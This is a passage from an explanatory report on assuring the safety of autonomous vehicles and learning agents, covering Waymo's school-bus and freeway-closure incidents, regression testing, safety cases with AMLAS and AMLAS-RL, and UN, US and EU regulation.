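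The collision at the officer's intersection shows how much the exact wording can matter. Two rules sound nearly the same in English:

- Don't move while an officer is signalling you to stop.
- If an officer signals you to stop, stay stopped until the officer signals you to go.

The first rule lets the car move as soon as it can't see the officer, while the second requires it to keep waiting. Writing the rule in temporal logic would require choosing between them, and a test in which a truck blocks the car's view would expose the wrong choice. The second rule also needs another condition that ends the wait, because an officer may walk away without signalling and leave the car waiting forever.

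Formal language would have helped less with the flooded road. "Slow down" and "stop" are equally easy to formalise, but somebody still has to decide what a car should do when it might not be able to cross the water and stopping dead could cause a rear-end crash.

A formal checker would not have helped the cars that missed the ramp closure signs. In January's school bus case, it might have approved the mistake, because the rule depends on whether the bus's signals are active, and a person had just told the car that they weren't. A log written from the car's point of view would show full compliance, although the camera on the bus showed a violation. A better requirement would cover the car's question to the person, for example by not letting a single "No" release a car that has already stopped for what looks like a school bus. Six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had demanded Waymo's criteria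 for when the car or a remote worker may decide to pass a stopped bus.

### Narrowing the operating domain

Restricting where the cars may go is the fastest remedy. Waymo did this on the day of the San Antonio flood, long before it could have retrained the software. A restriction also requires much less evidence than a software fix. A car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, and location records show whether it stayed off.

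Restricting where a car may drive works less well when the restricted area is harder to recognise. Waymo can put planned construction on its maps, but a crew may set out cones that no map shows. To follow a rule such as "avoid freeways with closed lanes", the car or its operator has to know which lanes are closed, and that was the original problem. This may be why the partial restriction on 6 November did not prevent the three entries on 9 November. A ban on all freeway trips should prevent such entries.

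Even a simple limit on where a car may drive can fail. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a routing error in October 2025 that sent a car onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, although Waymo had not yet cleared that car for freeways. The car stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Other drivers went around it safely for more than two minutes. Then an SUV swerving past it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The car had detected that it was outside its operating domain, but stopping in the lane created a new hazard.

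Keeping cars off freeways also means that regular service provides no evidence of whether they now handle closures, so Waymo has to gather that evidence with specialists on board. The DMV will lift its ban only after the company demonstrates that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### Showing that a fix worked

After a recall, NHTSA requires regular reports from the manufacturer. For the June freeway recall, NHTSA (2026) required eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. These reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which makes sense for a defect such as a faulty airbag, where owners have to bring the car to a garage. Waymo had updated every car by 29 June, so the figure reached 100% within two weeks, but it does not measure whether the update worked.

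Better evidence starts with regression tests, in which engineers rerun old situations after every change to check that the system still handles them correctly. The school bus fault came from a change elsewhere in the software, so tests run only after edits to the bus code would have missed it. The test set should include each known incident and variations on it, such as a bus that waits for ten minutes, an approach from a side street, an impatient driver behind, or a wrong answer from a remote worker. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" of the November update but doesn't describe how the validation was done.

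Regression tests cover only what somebody thought to include, so the developer also has to count violations on the road. The count needs a source other than the car, because a car that doesn't detect a stop arm won't report having passed it. Waymo's own monitoring did find an early case, but NHTSA learned of the problem from the media, and Austin's evidence came from cameras on its buses. These cameras are the closest thing the school bus rule has to an independent check.

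To judge whether a fix worked, investigators need to know how often cars could have broken the rule as well as how often they did. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and which software version was running at each incident. With both, anyone could calculate the share of encounters that ended in a violation before and after the update. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus per school week, ten weeks without a violation would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars fail in fewer than one encounter in 10,000.

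Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is weaker evidence than that, but still useful. Before the fix, the cars received 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, they would have received around 34 in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026, and the fleet was larger by then. Receiving none instead of 34 can't be luck, but police or schools may have issued fewer citations, or the cars may have spent less time near bus stops. The wording suggests that citations continued until about March, some four months after Waymo declared the remedy complete. If so, a later change probably solved more of the problem than the recall did. The encounter counts for each software version would show which of the two helped more.

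## Safety cases and what regulators require

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence into one argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car, that evidence can include traffic citation counts, regression tests and crash rates. British regulators have required safety cases in dangerous industries for decades, and new United Nations rules would require them for automated cars.

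### Claims, argument and evidence

Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a safety case as a combination of claims, arguments and evidence. Under the British Ministry of Defence definition they cite, a safety case must be convincing, understandable and valid, and it applies only to the environment it names.

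A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "every adult who uses this insulin agent in a clinic spends less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL". Evidence is a record, such as the results of a trial in which 20 adults averaged 2.5%. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to show that the 20 volunteers resemble later patients, and that a low average means each patient is below the limit. The second step fails, because one volunteer could have spent 15% of the time below 70 mg/dL while the other 19 averaged 1.8%. This gap is easier to notice when somebody has to write the argument down than when it is only implied by a results table.

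Most safety cases split a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers usually draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation or the similar Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation.

### A short safety case for an insulin agent

Suppose a developer has trained an insulin agent entirely on the UVA/Padova simulator's virtual patients. The main claim of the safety case is that the agent keeps the risk of low glucose acceptable for adults with type 1 diabetes who use it under supervision in a clinic. This claim rests on six smaller ones.

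| Claim | Evidence the developer could offer | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements are right | The diabetes association's limits, reviewed by doctors | A weekly percentage can hide one dangerous night |
| 2. The formal rules express them | The rules give the same verdicts as doctors on sample glucose records | How the rules count hours when the sensor is off |
| 3. The training data cover the operating domain | 100 varied virtual adults | The developers of the simulator filtered out the most unusual patients |
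| 4. The simulator is credible | A comparison with 96 real glucose traces | The traces come from 24 adults after two supervised meals |
| 5. The agent meets the rules | Simulated runs, a checker on each dose, a small trial | The simulated runs are only as good as claim 4, and the trial is too small to reveal rare failures |
| 6. Monitoring will catch what the developer missed | Sensor records and nurses' reports | A sensor that reads too high also hides the harm |

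Claim 4 is the weakest for this agent because most of the evidence for claim 5 depends on it. Claim 6 is the only one that can reveal a mistake in any of the others, but only after the mistake has reached a patient. In a clinic, a nurse with a glucose meter partly makes up for this.

The weakest claim can differ between agents. Waymo's school bus fault in 2025 fell under claim 2, because the software ranked the rule wrongly. The problem in January 2026 was a remote worker's wrong answer, which falls under claim 5 if the developer counts remote workers as part of the system. A safety case limited to the software would not have covered that error.

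### AMLAS, stage by stage

A developer who writes the safety case last may find that nobody collected the evidence it needs. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, has developers build the argument alongside the network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process and a set of template arguments. For a network that detects school buses, the six stages would go roughly like this:

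1. Scoping. The team describes the car, its operating domain and the network's job, and decides which of the car's safety requirements the network is responsible for.
2. Requirements. The team turns "stop for a signalling bus" into something a network can meet, such as detecting the bus at 80 metres and missing no more than a stated share.
3. Data. The team sets requirements for the data under four headings: relevance (the same cameras as the real car), accuracy (correct labels), balance (enough buses at dusk) and completeness (every kind of road in the domain). It then collects separate data for training, internal tests and verification.
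4. Learning. The developers train the network, record their design choices and run the internal tests.
5. Verification. A separate team tests the network on data that the developers have not seen, and uses formal proofs where it can.
6. Deployment. The team puts the network into the car, runs it through realistic scenarios and logs its errors.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument with the evidence it has gathered. If a requirement is not met, the team goes back to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence in the full process.

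AMLAS covers claims 2 to 5 best. It assumes the car's overall safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. The University of York has a companion method, SACE, for autonomous systems as a whole.

### Adapting the method to agents that learn by trial and error

AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from a fixed dataset, which people can inspect before training starts. An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, July 2025) therefore introduced AMLAS-RL.

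The main change is in stage 3, where separate plans for training, the developers' tests and verification replace the datasets. The developers may not see the verification plan. The four headings for data now cover the simulator and the training. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness) and give the agent the same kind of input that the real sensors will (relevance). The training has to revisit situations often enough (balance). This puts simulator credibility into the safety case before training begins, as it should. But AMLAS-RL sets no threshold for any of these, so the team still has to decide, for example, how accurate the simulator needs to be.

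Stage 2 also changes, because the safety of a steering decision often depends on the decisions around it, whereas a bus detector can be wrong about a single image. The requirements for the agent therefore apply to whole journeys and overlap with the requirements for the vehicle.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small wheeled vehicle that delivers goods, using a simulator called Safety-Gymnasium. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, keep out of eight unsafe zones as far as possible and avoid an obstacle. They set three requirements and tested the trained agent in four ways:

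| Requirement | Developers' test, 1,000 random runs | Verification, 500 random runs | Verification, 250 runs starting near the obstacle | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of runs | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

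The agent passed everything except the runs that started near the obstacle, where it missed two of the three requirements. It fell short of the requirement for reaching the goal by only six runs out of 250, which could be chance. It also spent 50% more time in unsafe zones than in the random runs, which is probably a real weakness. The team advised going back to stage 3, so stage 6 never took place. The method worked well here, because 250 runs aimed at a difficult situation revealed a problem that had not appeared in 1,500 random runs.

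The demonstration is less reassuring on unsafe zones, because the requirement applies to every mission but the tests report an average. If the vehicle spent 40 steps in the zones on 40% of missions and none on the rest, the average would be 16 and it would pass, despite breaking the requirement on 40% of missions. The 60.2% success rate is also too close to the limit to prove much, since an agent with a true success rate of 59% would score at least that well in about one test in five.

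The formal model is a simplified version of the vehicle's behaviour, built from 5,000 more runs in the same simulator, and a program called PRISM calculated the probabilities from it. The formulas printed in the paper are wrong. The paper labels a collision as state 2 and reaching the goal as state 3, but its formulas require state 2 in at least 60% of runs and state 3 in at most 10%, which means the vehicle must usually crash. The reward formula also subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would give the vehicle ten points for hitting the obstacle. The agent clearly did not learn to crash, so the team's software presumably had the right versions. But safety specialists made these errors while working on three simple requirements, and a program that checked only the syntax would not have caught them, so Claim 2 needs its own evidence.

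Imrie and colleagues did not test whether the simulator represents the vehicle accurately. The vehicle exists only in Safety-Gymnasium, so they could say that the simulation is perfect. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot trained in simulation, which would be a much harder test of the method.

### How assessors grade a safety case

Two standards describe what a safety case for an automated vehicle should contain. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) explain in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that UL 4600 is built around claims and covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes, including its safety culture and tools. ISO 5083 concentrates on design, verification and validation, and also covers monitoring after release. Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using both. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for training data.

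A standard can list topics without settling whether a particular argument is good. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring every claim twice. Procedural support measures whether the company has a properly specified process, and implementation support measures whether it can show that people applied it. For the school bus, the first score might depend on a written rule that engineers rerun all bus tests after any software change, and the second on records showing they did so for the August 2025 release. A separate score covers the state of each piece of evidence.

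The two scores distinguish companies that have good manuals from companies that follow them. But bottom-up scoring can assess only written claims. If no claim covered the conflict between waiting for a bus and keeping out of its way, every score could be high despite the fault. Schnelle and colleagues, several of whom work at Waymo, say that the scores are not conclusive on their own and are mainly meant to guide a company's internal improvements.

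*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) partly addresses missing claims. Its three-stage method compares a developer's argument with safety cases that experts have already reviewed, then evaluates the quality of the evidence. For example, the comparison can reveal that a developer forgot remote workers, but only if the reference case includes them. Wagner has applied the method to several developers' safety cases, and writes that methods for evaluating safety cases are less developed than methods for constructing them.

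### Objections to safety cases

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that analysts should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

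Supporters reply that a good safety case already includes a search for reasons it might be wrong. Under the hidden verification plan in AMLAS, one team has the job of finding failures, and some developers record every doubt they can think of about an argument and then answer each one. These measures are sensible, but they depend on the team wanting to find problems. For Waymo's school bus remedy, an obvious doubt to record would have been that cars may pass buses for reasons unrelated to the fault being fixed, and the later violations suggest that this doubt was justified.

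A second problem is that safety cases rarely state how confident a reader should be. If each of the six claims for the insulin agent is 95% likely to be true and the claims are independent, the probability that all six are true is only 74%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how they are related. This is not the probability that the agent is safe, because a false claim doesn't necessarily make the agent dangerous, but it shows how small doubts about each claim can add up to a larger doubt about the whole argument.

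Calculating an overall figure can also mislead. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined proposed techniques for doing this in 2017 and showed that they can produce implausible results. Correa-Jullian and colleagues take a middle position, which seems right. They argue that developers should state their uncertainties about both the system and the argument itself, and put numbers on them where possible. A developer can calculate a bound for claim 5 from the number of trials, but a number for claim 1 would mostly be a guess.

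Developers usually pay the people who assess their safety cases, and an assessor who is too strict may not get the next contract. Wagner's approach lets developers improve a case repeatedly during development, which probably makes it better, but an assessor who suggested improvements is then partly judging their own advice. The usual defence of this arrangement is that few people outside the industry have the expertise. Government authorities can review the result, but vehicle approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop machine learning, according to a summary of a UN proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses, helps more than a second opinion on the developer's own documents.

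No study appears to have measured whether safety cases make systems safer than other forms of regulation do. Such a study would be difficult because governments have usually introduced safety cases after a disaster, alongside other reforms that could also explain any later fall in accidents. Britain did this for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Support for safety cases rests mostly on the reasonable idea that a written argument is easier to criticize than an unwritten one.

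### The UN rules for automated vehicles

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for the first global rules on automated driving. The rules cover systems that can do all of the driving in the conditions they are designed for, including those that hand control back to a driver. They exclude driver assistance such as lane keeping.

The forum passed two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, including Japan, South Korea and EU members, and is binding on those that apply it. A vehicle approved in one of these countries can be sold in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the US, China and Canada. It is a template, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

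Neither version binds any manufacturer yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object by the end of January 2027. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties took part in the unanimous June vote, so a block is unlikely.

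The rules require each manufacturer to have an audited safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitors it after release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that manufacturers must report significant incidents and fit vehicles with data recorders. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a chair of the drafting group said at a March meeting that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

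This approach suits systems that change often and meet situations that testing can't fully cover, but it makes the safety case hard to review. For example, there are no mileage records for careful drivers alone, so reviewers have to judge a manufacturer's argument that its system is as safe as those drivers, without a direct measurement.

UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The authority can run its own confirmatory tests. According to a proposed explanation of the draft on GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may be virtual if the tools can simulate the situation. If the authority used the manufacturer's simulator, the test would check whether the manufacturer had reported its results honestly, but it would repeat any errors in the simulator.

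The rules still have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed in September requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement. A November guidance document covers the structure of the safety case and the approach to test environments, and a second phase of work is under way.

European Union approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. The rules also include criteria for judging simulation results.

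### The US position

The US voted for the global template but has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a regulation once the forum passes it. A country that decides it can't do so must notify the forum and give the reason. The vote therefore doesn't oblige any US manufacturer to write a safety case.

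NHTSA also dropped a proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have shared safety information and been evaluated, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The agency is now replacing its 2017 guidance one chapter at a time with new voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and verification, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and comments are open until 31 July 2027.

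A binding standard may follow. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium to develop a national performance standard, which would replace the differing state rules. Congress has not settled how far federal law should override state law, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Until it does, federal control consists mainly of investigations and recalls after something has gone wrong, and permits such as California's are the main check before release.

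### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, allow for human oversight, and reach appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. They must also monitor the system after release. The Act doesn't require a safety case by name, and the documentation would contain much of the same evidence but no explicit argument from that evidence to the claim that the system is safe.

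An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists itself | Emergency patient triage, safety components in road traffic management | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | Medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

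An insulin-dosing agent would fall in the second row, so its developer has until August 2028 to meet the duties specific to AI, such as those on training data. The basic approval process under medical device law, which already requires clinical evidence, still applies in the meantime.

The 2024 text of the EU AI Act put AI safety components of machinery in the same group as medical devices. A new machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, also requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Cars are mostly exempt from the Act's direct duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

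### Synthetic training data and formal specifications in the rules

None of these laws sets specific requirements for synthetic training data. The UN's credibility criteria apply to the tools manufacturers use for testing, so they would seem not to cover a simulator used only for training. However, a manufacturer would struggle to explain in a safety case why a car is safe without discussing how its driving system was trained. In October the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would cover the whole life of the data and avoid the need for a new approval each time a model is updated, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposed considering requirements for cars in which a single AI model handles everything from camera input to steering. Neither proposal is a rule yet.

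The AI Act comes closer, because its data duties apply to training. Datasets, whether of real or artificial patients, have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Where the Act mentions synthetic data, it treats them mainly as a way to protect privacy. For example, it expects providers to try them before using sensitive personal data to look for bias. The Act's wording also fits reinforcement learning poorly, since an agent that practises in a simulator may never have had a dataset to inspect. AMLAS-RL applies the same requirements to the simulator, which would be a sensible way to read the duty, but no regulator has to accept it. In the US, the FDA's discussion paper on generative medical devices is not binding.

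No regulator on this list requires formal specifications either. The UN rules require automated cars to obey traffic law, but leave the manufacturer to turn that law into instructions software can follow. A manufacturer could write those instructions in temporal logic and present the formulas as evidence for claim 2, or write them in English and test the car's compliance on the road.
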